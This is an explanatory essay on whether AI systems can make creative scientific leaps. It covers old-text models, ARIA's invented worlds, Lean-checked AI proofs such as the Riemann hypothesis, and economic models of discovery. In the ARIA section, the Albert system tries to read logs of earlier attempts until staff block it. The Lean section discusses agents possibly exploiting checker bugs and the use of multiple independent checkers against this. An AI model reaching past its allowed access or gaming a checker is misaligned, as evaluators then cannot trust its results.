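Wolf argues from his own career. He was an excellent student who could guess what the examiners would ask, but he found he was a mediocre researcher when he started a PhD. He could not come up with ideas that were not already in a book, and he found it hard to doubt what he had learned. He thinks people wrongly picture Einstein as a very good student with even better marks. Wolf thinks the decisive skill is asking a question that everyone else considers silly or settled, as Copernicus did when he proposed that the Earth goes round the Sun.

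The usual tests of AI do not measure the ability to make creative leaps. Wolf names Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, which consist of very hard questions with definite answers that the examiners already know. In 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo played a famous move, the 37th of its second game against Lee Sedol, that professional players at first took for a mistake. Wolf calls it a top student's answer to a question that the rules of Go had already defined. In his view, inventing Go would be the equivalent of what Einstein did.

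In Boden's terms, Move 37 was exploratory, and Wolf wants transformation. He also claimed in 2025 that language models had not produced any new knowledge by connecting previously unrelated facts. That claim is now outdated, because in May 2026 an internal OpenAI model used techniques from two fields of mathematics to disprove an 80-year-old conjecture by Paul Erdős. Zhang reports that Mullainathan considers the disproof a genuine conceptual advance because the model introduced some small new abstractions, although it still built on ideas in the existing literature.

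It is hard to say in advance how far combining existing ideas can go. Wolf's own list of paradigm shifts includes the use of CRISPR for gene editing, which combined two things biologists already knew about. General relativity also drew on older ideas, including the mathematics of curved space from the 1850s and the idea of a field from the study of electricity. Einstein supplied a principle for choosing which ideas to combine. If CRISPR counts as a leap, then recombination can produce leaps, and the critics need some way to tell an ordinary combination from a revolutionary one before the results are known.

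The point about questions is stronger, because Erdős asked the question that the model answered. Shalyt, Regev and colleagues (2026) give a plausible reason why models seldom ask odd questions in *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* Training on next-word prediction and then on people's ratings favours what most people in a field already think, but revolutionary work looks wrong to most of them until it changes their minds. The physicists Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller looked for superconductivity in ceramic materials for years while their colleagues thought they were unlikely to succeed. A model that drops an idea as soon as it meets disagreement would have stopped early. However, this describes how companies train models today, and they could train them differently. Wolf says much the same.

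A further objection to both Wolf and Zahavy is that very few people pass the test they set. Wolf puts the number of true paradigm shifts at perhaps one or two a year, in a world with millions of researchers. By that standard almost every working scientist lacks creativity, including most of those who make useful discoveries. A program that never met the Einstein standard could still do the work of a good chemist.

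Wolf can answer this because he agrees with Amodei that rare shifts account for most of what science achieves in a century. If they are right, a program that can do everything else speeds up the less important part. AI might still add a lot, because human scientists could supply the leaps while programs worked through the consequences. But progress would then depend on a small number of people, and on whether they get the time and training to have such ideas.

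### Models that have read only old texts

In February 2026, at an AI summit in New Delhi, Hassabis proposed training a language model only on what people knew up to 1911 to test whether it could come up with general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Hassabis thinks this would show whether a system has general intelligence.

A 1911 cutoff makes the test easier than it sounds. Einstein published the equivalence principle in a review article in 1907 and returned to it in a 1911 paper, so a model trained on complete physics journals up to 1911 would have been exposed to it. The model would still have to find the mathematics that fits the principle, but Zahavy already accepts that a language model could plausibly do that. A test of his claim would need texts that stop before 1907.

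*The Einstein Test* (2025) makes a similar proposal in more detail. It began as a test for superintelligence, and by May 2026 it had become a test of whether AI can make transformative discoveries. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough without telling the developers which one. The committee assembles everything known before the breakthrough and checks that the system has seen nothing later. The examiners tell the system which problems troubled scientists at the time. The system can ask for experiments, and a team of experts supplies the results if scientists of the period could have obtained them. The system passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

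Allowing experiments is a strength because it answers Felin and Holweg's complaint that a model can only look backwards. Telling the system which problems to work on is a weakness, at least for anyone who agrees with Wolf that finding the problem is the hard part. A prompt can also very easily give the answer away. One suggested prompt for special relativity asks the system to explain time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Einstein derived that effect from his new postulates, and nobody had measured it by 1905.

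Some researchers have already built models on old texts. Michael Hla, who works independently, trained one called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and looked for signs of quantum mechanics and relativity. He described observations to it, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal. He also gave it the thought experiment with the accelerating lift. Zhang reports that one of its answers described light as breaking up into a large number of independent pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea that light comes in packets. The model usually failed, and tended to imitate the style of old physics books without connecting the observations.

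A single good answer among many poor ones is hard to interpret, because someone who already knows the right theory will notice the one sentence that resembles it. Newton thought of light as a stream of particles, so some old books already contained a similar idea. Hla would need to show that the model favoured its good answer over its poor ones, or could work out the good answer's consequences.

*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court cases. It is the largest model of this type that its makers know of. They also trained a second model of the same design on modern web pages, to separate the effect of the old texts from the effect of the model's size.

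They have not tested talkie on relativity, and could not do so fairly, because the theory was 15 years old by the end of 1930. They suggest later inventions as targets, including the helicopter, the photocopier and Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. So far they have tried a simpler test, in which they gave talkie a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked it to write new ones, with 100 attempts per problem. It did far worse than its twin, although larger versions did slightly better than smaller ones. Every correct answer was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. In the best case, the model was given a function that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and wrote the function that decodes it by changing a plus sign to a minus.

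Levine and colleagues report two problems that will affect anyone who tries Hassabis's test. The first is that scanning errors make old text less useful for training. For the same amount of computing, a model trained on machine-scanned text reached only 30 percent of the performance of one trained on text that people had transcribed. Automatic cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. The second is that later facts get into the training data, for example through a modern introduction to an old book. Talkie learned some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

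The failures of such small models are very weak evidence about abduction. Talkie was trained on about a fiftieth as much text as large models were in early 2024, and it can hardly write a two-line program from examples. Nobody would expect a person with those abilities to discover curved space. To blame the failures on an inability to make creative leaps, a researcher would need to show that the model can do everything else the discovery requires, such as follow the mathematics once given the principle. A researcher can check this with a modern twin, a model of the same design trained on recent text. If the twin has read about relativity and still cannot use it to solve a problem, the old-text model probably fails because it is small.

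A success would mean much more, provided nobody could trace it to a leak. But a model strong enough to have a fair chance may be hard to build. Levine and colleagues think they can collect more than a trillion tokens of historical text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would be much weaker than those that have found new mathematics, and using only text from before 1907 would leave even less to train on.

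### Made-up worlds with hidden laws

Another way to stop a model from remembering the answer is to invent the laws. ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built five virtual worlds for *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026), covering chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics and causal relationships. Each had about five rules, and things in it behaved quite differently from how they do on Earth. ARIA has kept the details secret so that they don't end up in training data.

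The staff then built a system called Albert, in which a language model plays several roles in turn. It begins by exploring the world with three to six simulated instruments. As a theorist, it proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each. As a director, it picks one to test, and as a technician, it carries out the experiment. The cycle repeats until the director judges the theory complete or 24 hours have passed. ARIA ran Albert with Google and OpenAI models, from Gemini 2.5 Pro to GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

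GPT-5.5 found all five rules of the chemistry world, while Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In the causal world, Gemini found every relationship and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in the ecology, physics or genetics worlds, and those worlds had some rules that no model found. Scores had risen substantially over the previous six months, and OpenAI and Google have both released stronger models since.

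ARIA scored generously, counting the best of three attempts for each world and taking off nothing for wrong rules. A system that submitted twenty guesses, five of them right, would have received full marks. In a real laboratory, someone would have to pay to test the fifteen false positives. ARIA also found that Albert sometimes tried to read the logs of earlier attempts, so the staff had to block its access.

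Even so, the results count against the strongest versions of the critics' claim. The rules contradicted what the models had read about the real world, and the models found many of these rules by designing experiments. Felin and Holweg say that people use theories to intervene in the world and generate new data, and Albert did this on a small scale. Proposing a rule to explain a surprising measurement is also abduction in Peirce's sense.

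It was still a limited kind of discovery. ARIA's staff had decided that each world had a handful of definite rules, told the system to look for them, and supplied instruments that could reveal them. Einstein, by contrast, had no assurance that there was anything to find. The experiment also does not show whether the hidden rules needed new concepts or only unusual combinations of old ones, and ARIA can't settle this publicly without revealing how its worlds work.

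### What physicists think is missing

Shalyt and colleagues, of the Technion in Israel and MIT, reviewed what AI has contributed to physics. They sort discoveries into three categories: new solutions or predictions, new equations or laws, and new principles or mathematical frameworks. AI has plenty of results in the first category, including AlphaFold and GraphCast's weather forecasts. It has a few in the second, such as a formula for the concentration of dark matter that a program derived from the distribution of nearby cosmic structures. They find no AI discoveries in the third, where they place calculus and general relativity.

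Pessimists also think that AI is moving away from creative leaps. Astronomers first predicted eclipses from repeating patterns, then Kepler found equations for the orbits, and then Newton found principles that explained the equations. Early physics programs looked for equations, but the most celebrated recent ones make excellent predictions without any. Companies and researchers have chosen to reward accuracy, so the trend reflects their priorities as much as any limit on the technology.

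Shalyt and colleagues see no fundamental limit on AI's creativity, and cite Move 37, the Erdős result and the counterexample Anthropic's Fable model found to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous problem in algebra. They write, "Novelty is cheap in a sufficiently large search space." They think AI falls short in estimating which new ideas will be worth the effort. The best physicists have a feeling for this but rarely write it down, so models have little to learn it from. This is close to what Polanyi called tacit knowledge, and it shifts the question from whether programs can have unusual ideas to whether they can recognise the good ones.

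One remedy they suggest is a program that works the opposite way from a proof checker such as Lean, which verifies what follows from fixed axioms. The program would propose temporary axioms, work out what they predict, compare the predictions with data, and replace the axioms when the two disagree. Parts of this already exist for particle physics, where software can start from a theory that holds at low energies and search for deeper theories that would produce it.

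They also recommend both of the tests described above, old texts and artificial worlds, because the results could separate two explanations that are easy to confuse, a weakness in the program and a difficulty in physics itself. Physicists have not produced a theory on the scale of general relativity for several decades either. The remaining theories may be too complicated to find, or impossible to check with any affordable experiment. If a program could rediscover old theories and find simple laws in invented worlds, but still came up with nothing comparable about the real world, the obstacle might be in physics and not in the program.

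## What AI has discovered in mathematics

The optimists' strongest evidence comes from mathematics. In 2026 AI programs settled some of its most famous open problems, including the Riemann hypothesis of 1859. Computers checked many of the proofs step by step, so mathematicians did not have to rely on the claims of the companies that announced them.

### How a computer checks a proof

A proof in a mathematics journal leaves out steps that a trained reader can fill in. A *machine-checked proof* states every step in a formal language, and a program has checked each one against the basic rules of logic. People spent about 20 work-years writing a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). In 2026 Anthropic's AI turned the known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into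 a formal one in 11 days.

Lean is the most popular formal language among mathematicians. In Lean, a proof is code that produces evidence of a specified kind. For example, suppose the claim is that the square of an even number is even. Evidence that a number n is even is another number k with n = 2k. A proof is therefore a procedure that takes any n and its k, and returns a number whose double is n². Returning 2k² works, because 2 × 2k² = (2k)². Lean accepts the code only if it returns the right kind of evidence in every case. Long proofs combine thousands of such procedures, many of them from Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

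Someone writing a proof in the proof assistant Lean can type "sorry" to skip a step, and Lean will treat that step as done. *The Math Is Haunted* (Abramov, 2025) uses this to "prove" that 2 equals 2 without giving any argument. Lean can also list everything a finished theorem assumes. A complete proof relies on at most three standard axioms, and a leftover "sorry" appears in the list as an extra axiom.

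A small part of Lean called the kernel checks every proof, so only an error in the kernel could let a false theorem through. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people discovered several in Lean's kernel and in similar programs. Some wondered whether an AI agent might exploit such a bug instead of finding a real proof. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. He and other Lean developers recommend running each proof through several checkers written by different people, because such checkers are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner has also built a checker and formally proved that it cannot accept a false theorem.

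### What the check leaves out

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard lists four questions to ask about Lean code, especially code written by AI. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind? Does the code compile? Does it prove that exact statement? Does the proof avoid exploiting a bug in the kernel? Computers can answer the last three, but the first needs a person who understands both the mathematics and the code.

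Buzzard's example is a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. His code refers to "natural numbers", which in Lean include zero. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false, and nobody could prove it. It would be harder to notice that a statement was accidentally too weak, because it could still have a valid proof.

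The danger grows with the number of definitions. The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The AI company Axiom has produced a machine-checked proof of the theorem, whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard has not met anyone who claims to have checked the definitions of the most exotic groups on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, presumably because a mistake in the list would probably have made the theorem false.

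Lean also can't show whether a theorem matters. It would check a proof of the Riemann hypothesis the same way it checks a proof that 2 equals 2. Of the four stages of discovery, a proof checker automates the test but not the choice of question.

### Results with little human guidance

OpenAI's models produced many of their results without an expert guiding them through the argument. In August 2026 the company announced *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. An internal model found the arguments using computation that would have cost customers roughly $2,000. People then wrote the papers with the model's help, and the model translated each argument into Lean.

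In September an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars each. It proved that the standard equations for moving fluids can break down even when the forces acting on the fluid are smooth. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that rumours about the proof's origins had circulated among mathematicians before the announcement, and that OpenAI denied all the allegations.

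The largest release came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts. The company had tried about 4,000 problems and reported results on 372 of them, according to *菲尔兹奖得主陶哲轩点名批评OpenAI* (Lü, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. That is about 9 percent, and some of the results were only partial progress, but it is still a remarkable rate for questions that mathematicians had left open. Most of the results came from a single prompt, according to a Quanta Magazine article summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026).

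OpenAI withdrew three of the papers the next day because of a sign error. None of the three came with Lean code, which accompanied about 45 percent of the release. In about 38 of the 290 cases with code, the code neither states nor proves the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary of the paper. Buzzard points out that OpenAI never said otherwise. He has no reason to think that the remaining checks would fail, but he wants someone to run them.

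On 26 October OpenAI published three more results in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The first is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can concentrate. OpenAI's models found the proof on 18 October and formalized it in Lean a day later. The result also settles the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns shapes that contain a needle in every direction. In the plane, such a shape can have zero area, but the conjecture says that it must still be two-dimensional in a precise sense, and that the same holds in higher dimensions. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional case only in 2025.

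The second result disproves the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the number of steps needed to solve certain logic puzzles grows exponentially with their size. Computer scientists had used this assumption for years to argue that other problems are hard. The third result concerns the mathematical foundations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together.

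In November OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture says that any two corners of a polyhedron, a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, are connected by a fairly short path along its edges, one whose length grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions. The simplex method, a standard way to solve planning problems such as scheduling deliveries, moves from corner to corner of such a shape in search of the best plan. Because some shapes have corners with no short path between them, no rule for choosing the next corner can keep the search short in every case. The researcher Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), counts the conjecture as one of the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI solved the other on the same day, by finding an efficient method for these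 planning problems whose number of steps does not depend on how many digits the numbers in the problem have. The Hirsch disproof has passed a check in Lean, a computer program for verifying proofs.

Smaller companies can do this too. Physical Superintelligence, a startup, proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture in early November with a research system that runs on an unreleased Anthropic model. The system found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026). The theorem shows that for yes-or-no questions about random, unstructured inputs, an ordinary computer can nearly always get the answer without reading exponentially more of the data than a quantum computer does. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people the conjecture is named after, writes in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026)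 that human experts have worked through and understood the proof.

### Results with an expert's guidance

Google DeepMind posted a proof of one case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture on 2 December. Whole numbers break down into primes in only one way, but this is no longer true if the square root of −5 is added to the number system, where 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). An object called the class group measures how far a number system is from having unique factorization, and Cohen and Lenstra predicted in the 1980s how often each possible class group should occur. A team of AI agents running on an internal version of Gemini 4 proved the case under the guidance of the mathematician Carlo Pagano, according to Radar Digital's *DeepMind says it has proven a case of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026). A computer checked the main theorems.

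The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how evenly prime numbers are spread, also had an expert behind it. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and a classical formula estimates about 78,628, which is 130 too many. Under the hypothesis, this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number up to which primes are counted, which for a million is 1,000. An equivalent version is that all the important zeros of a function called zeta lie on a single line.

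In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a staff member had asked an unreleased version of its AI model, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the critical line from 41.6 percent to 67.2 percent. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, then spent months working on the problem with Claude and announced a proof on 20 November. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so he released only the Lean code, which is 17 million lines long.

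*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community, 2026) describes the check, which took about a day. Specialists had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib. Volunteers copied it into a separate file and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports a separate check on computers at the University of Waterloo. All 175,187 files compiled, and the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms.

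The Riemann case does not establish that the hardest problems still need an expert to direct the program. The August attempt fell well short and the guided one succeeded, but Anthropic may have used a stronger model the second time. OpenAI's models also reached results such as local smoothing in quite different conditions. Separating the expert's effect from the model's would require giving the same model the same problem with and without help, which none of these projects did.

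The expert's role also differed from the one Tranchero describes in drug research, where experts discard bad candidates before anyone pays for tests. Alpöge didn't need to do that, because Lean rejects a wrong proof at little cost. He contributed earlier, by suggesting which ideas might be worth combining.

### What kind of creativity the Riemann proof shows

The proof grew out of an easier version of the problem, solved long ago, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. That version comes down to showing that certain equations do not have too many solutions. In 1969 Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to do this by constructing an extra polynomial that equals zero at every solution. A polynomial of degree d has at most d zeros, so a low degree limits the number of solutions.

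Stepanov got a much better limit by making his polynomial vanish several times at each solution, just as x² vanishes twice at zero. If a polynomial of degree d vanishes m times at each solution, there can be at most d/m solutions. Detecting repeated zeros requires derivatives, and whole numbers don't have derivatives, so it was hard to see how the method could apply to ordinary primes.

Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in a simplified setting, and Alpöge then directed the work towards a similar situation in number theory. There they used theta lifts, an established technique that turns one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift has roughly the same effect as repeating a zero one more time. Claude then proposed chaining together a number of lifts equal to the square root of the range of numbers under study, or about 1,000 lifts for primes up to a million. Alpöge expects this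 step to astonish other number theorists.

In Boden's terms, most of this is combinational creativity. Alpöge describes the plan as a combination of two different ideas, and the number theorist Filippo Nuccio, quoted in Quanta, said that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years. Few people could know all of that well enough to combine it, so a program trained on the whole literature has an advantage. The length of the chain looks more like exploratory creativity, since it takes a known technique further than anyone had thought to. Although a finished proof is pure deduction, finding this one also required Claude to guess that a chain of this length would make the argument work, before anyone could check it.

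It is too early to say whether the proof also contains a transformational idea, one that changes how mathematicians think about numbers. The best-informed assessment comes from Alpöge, who helped to find the proof and works for the company that makes Claude. Other mathematicians are still trying to follow the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true."

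They have made progress, though. Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide in the style of classical number theory. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen further statements that still need readable proofs.

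None of this answers Wolf's complaint that AI does not ask the important questions, because Riemann posed this question in 1859 and the ambition to solve it came from Alpöge. But the proof counts heavily against any claim that recombining known ideas produces only minor results.

### The protest of the Fields medallists

On 11 September 2026, three days after the Navier-Stokes announcement, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published a declaration. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026) gives the full text. The signatories accept that language models can now solve major problems in many fields, but they object to companies using these problems as a benchmark, because solving them is "only a tool and proxy" for understanding.

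The medallists argue that famous problems were useful because, for most of history, nobody could solve one without new insights, so a solution was a reliable sign of them. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying the proof until a student could learn it from a textbook. If a program delivers the answer without that work, the answer stops being a sign of understanding. The medallists also say that rushed announcements leave no time to credit earlier researchers, and that working on old problems teaches students to find new ones.

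The declaration had more than 7,000 signatures within a week, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). The site also published an objection from Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind. He agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding, but says that what counts as understanding has changed before. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups already ran to thousands of pages, more than any one person could fully absorb. He doesn't see it as a defect if an AI proof takes a "village of mathematicians" to interpret. Tim Gowers, another Fields medallist, refused to sign and published his reasons.

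Thousands of mathematicians have signed the Leiden Declaration, an earlier statement that reserves credit for human beings, according to Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026). OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author.

The October release made relations worse. Dana Moshkovitz, a computer scientist who has worked for years on the unique games conjecture, one of the problems the release covered, read the relevant papers and complained of baffling constructions, vague steps and puzzling citations. A group of mathematicians called AHM said that publishing over 700 documents at once was a display of power, not scholarship, and called on colleagues to stop working with OpenAI. A separate advisory group on mathematics and AI had already asked laboratories to disclose their prompts, costs and failures, and not to test hard problems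 on models that outsiders cannot use. OpenAI said it had drawn on this advice, and AHM replied that OpenAI had ignored the main point.

OpenAI responded to its critics mostly by changing how it publishes. With the local smoothing proof, it described its manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that still had to become scientific understanding. It asked outside experts to act as "shepherds", who organise groups to study each result and advise on how to release it. OpenAI thus conceded much of the medallists' point about understanding, but it left academics with most of the work and still decides which problems to work on and when.

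In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede go further than the medallists and argue that something that gives people no insight is not a proof. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof", since the Riemann hypothesis is true under either definition. Their concern about insight is more important, because mathematicians had long believed the hypothesis and had proved many theorems that assume it. Those theorems are now certain, which is a gain, but new methods could help with unsolved problems, and mathematicians can use those methods only once they understand them.

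Understanding may come later, as it has with other recent proofs. Experts understood the Aaronson-Ambainis proof within weeks. By the time Quanta Magazine published *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), they had also made sense of an AI proof of that hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. One mathematician called the result's implications "staggering". The worry is that proofs will appear faster than people can understand them. McBurnett quotes Tao's proposal that mathematicians give less prestige to whoever proves something first and more to those who explain it well.

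Formalizing all of mathematics in Lean would not solve this by itself. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalization effort but think a rushed one would probably do lasting damage.

### What carries over to the laboratory

The biggest difference between mathematics and laboratory science is the cost of failure. OpenAI's model made no progress on more than 3,600 of its 4,000 problems, and these failures used computing time. A drug company that tried 4,000 molecules would have to pay to make and test each one, so knowing which to drop is worth far more to the company.

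Being able to check answers quickly also helps in training, as it does in Go, because a program can learn from millions of attempts a day. Biologists cannot run experiments at that rate. A proof can also be written entirely in symbols, whereas growing cells or purifying a protein depends partly on manual skill that is hard to write down.

Some of AI's mathematical ability transfers to other sciences. Theoretical physicists spend much of their time deriving the consequences of equations, and programs that can prove theorems should help with that directly. A program that combines ideas from distant parts of number theory might do the same with distant parts of biology, but its hypotheses would still need laboratory tests.

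Stating the question correctly is also a problem outside mathematics, where it is harder to solve. Buzzard's faulty version of Fermat's Last Theorem resembles a clinical trial that measures the wrong thing. A drug can lower cholesterol without preventing heart attacks, and a program that searches for drugs to lower cholesterol will still find it. Mathematicians can detect such a mismatch by reading the definitions carefully, but doctors may need years of data.

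The medallists' complaint applies less to medicine, because patients benefit from a treatment that works even if nobody knows why. *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It* (Heidari and Mohseni, 2026) points out that doctors used general anaesthesia for more than a century without a full explanation of how it works, and still prescribe lithium without one. The paper suggests labelling such findings as verified but not yet understood, and giving priority to research that explains them. An explanation helps doctors predict when a treatment will fail, for example in patients unlike those in the trial. Users of a theorem don't have this problem, because its statement includes all the conditions under which it holds.

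## Discovery as a search guided by prediction and judgment

Agrawal and colleagues model discovery as a search in which every test takes time or money. This is true of a chemist's experiments, but checking a program's proofs in Lean takes little of either. Their model is the most detailed case for the view that AI speeds up invention when skilled people choose among its suggestions.

### What research productivity measures

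With Ȧ standing for new ideas per year, A for existing ideas and S for scientists, Romer's formula gives research productivity as

ω = Ȧ / (A × S)

Suppose a field has 1,000 ideas and 10 scientists, who add 50 ideas in a year. Knowledge grows by 5 percent, or 0.5 percent per scientist, so ω is 0.005. If the same scientists still add 50 ideas a year when the field has 2,000, ω is half as large even though their output hasn't changed.

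Bloom and his colleagues used this strict measure when they found research productivity falling. Under it, productivity is constant only if a fixed number of scientists keeps knowledge growing at a steady rate. Agrawal and colleagues use it too, to stay consistent with earlier research, but concede that new ideas per scientist, Ȧ / S, may be a more natural measure. By that measure, semiconductor researchers became more productive even as their ω fell.

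They then split ω into α × β × γ × δ, the factors for question, idea, design and testing. Two small calculations give β and γ and show where AI could help.

### The chance of finding an idea

In the model, new ideas are combinations of old ones. Richard Robson, who shared the 2025 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, combined the structure of diamond, in which each carbon atom bonds to four others, with the attraction between metal ions and certain molecules. He got an orderly crystal full of cavities, where most chemists would have expected a tangle. This kind of material is now called a metal-organic framework.

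With A existing ideas, each idea is either in a combination or out of it. That makes 2^A possibilities, or 2^A − 1 without the empty one. Ten ideas allow 1,023 combinations, and 300 ideas allow more than there are atoms in the observable universe. No team can consider them all, so Agrawal and colleagues assume that it considers a smaller number, J:

J = ((2^A)^φ − 1) / φ

φ (phi) sets how quickly J grows with the number of possible combinations. If φ is 1, the team considers every combination. If φ is very close to zero, (2^A)^φ is almost exactly 1 + φ × A × ln 2, where ln 2 is about 0.69. Subtracting 1 and dividing by φ gives J ≈ 0.69 × A, so a team with 100 ideas to draw on considers about 69 combinations.

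Let b be the small chance that any one of these combinations gives an idea worth pursuing. One combination fails with probability 1 − b, and all J of them fail with probability (1 − b)^J, which is very close to e^(−bJ). The chance p of finding at least one good idea is therefore

p = 1 − e^(−bJ) = 1 − e^(−βA), where β = b × ln 2

When βA is small, e^(−βA) is close to 1 − βA, so p is close to βA. For example, if b is one in 1,000 and A is 100, βA is 6.9 percent and the exact value of p is 6.7 percent.

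Doubling the stock of ideas thus doubles the chance of a new one, as Romer's formula requires. Agrawal and colleagues say they chose strong assumptions to get this result. Their derivation shows that Romer's formula is compatible with a search over combinations, but it is not evidence that real scientists search this way. The approximation also becomes inaccurate as knowledge accumulates. With 5,000 ideas, βA would be about 3.5, an impossible probability, while the exact formula gives 97 percent. Beyond that point, more ideas hardly improve the team's chances, and the growth rate of knowledge falls.

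AI could raise β by suggesting better combinations to the team, since a language model is trained on a far wider range of text than any specialist has read. But someone still has to choose which combinations deserve thought and recognise a good one. The mathematician Jacques Hadamard, following Henri Poincaré, described invention as "discernment, choice."

### The number of tests

Once a team has an idea, it has to find a design that works. Suppose exactly one of N molecules will bind to the protein. If the chemists pick at random, each test succeeds with probability 1/N. A program trained on successful molecules proposes promising ones more often, and γ is the average probability that a molecule it proposes will pass the test.

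The average number of tests, T, follows from a short argument. The team always runs the first test. With probability γ it succeeds and stops. With probability 1 − γ it fails, and the team is back where it started, with T more tests to expect:

T = 1 + (1 − γ) × T, so T = 1/γ

A team with a 1 percent success rate needs 100 tests on average to succeed once, and a team with a 4 percent rate needs 25. This calculation holds only if the success rate, γ, stays the same after each failure. That is reasonable when the team tests only a tiny part of a vast search space.

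The last factor, δ, is the number of tests one scientist can run in a period. Multiplying the four stages, α × βA × γ × δ, gives new ideas per scientist, and dividing the result by A gives ω.

Suppose such a team comes up with a question in half of all years, has a 6.7 percent chance of a workable idea, and needs 100 tests for a success. If each scientist can run 50 tests a year, the team needs two scientists and succeeds about once in 30 years. If AI doubles γ, 50 tests are enough and one scientist can run them. Output per scientist has doubled, but the team still succeeds about once in 30 years. Society gets more discoveries only if the second scientist finds another question to work on. Better design tools therefore make good questions and ideas more valuable.

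Even perfect prediction programs could not raise a scientist's output above δ, the number of tests she can run, because the first three terms, α, βA and γ, are probabilities and cannot exceed 1.

### Testing the best candidates first

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) work out the best way for a team to test candidates when a predictive model has given each one a probability of success. The team tests the candidates in order, starting with the most likely to succeed. It stops when one succeeds, or when the next candidate's probability of success, multiplied by the value of a success, is less than the cost of a test. If a success is worth $100 million and a test costs $2 million, the team stops once the next candidate's probability of success falls below 2 percent.

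A better predictor makes the candidates' chances of success more uneven. Suppose three candidates have chances of 30, 20 and 10 percent. The search succeeds about 50 percent of the time and takes 2.3 tests on average. A better predictor might put the chances at 50, 7 and 3 percent, which add up to the same total, but the search now succeeds about 55 percent of the time and takes 2.0 tests on average. Agrawal and colleagues point out that the number of candidates worth testing may rise or fall, because a better predictor also rules out more of them.

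The ranking changes when successes differ in value. The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1979 that it can be better to try long shots early. Suppose one drug has a 10 percent chance of earning $100 million and another has a 50 percent chance of earning $20 million. Each test costs $1 million, and the company stops at the first success. Both drugs are worth $10 million on average before costs. Testing the long shot first earns $17.1 million on average, and testing the safer drug first earns $13.5 million, because an early small success ends the search before the company tries for the large one. A program can estimate the chances, but it takes judgment to decide how much a treatment for a rare disease is worth compared with a slightly better painkiller.

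### Why more candidates can slow a search

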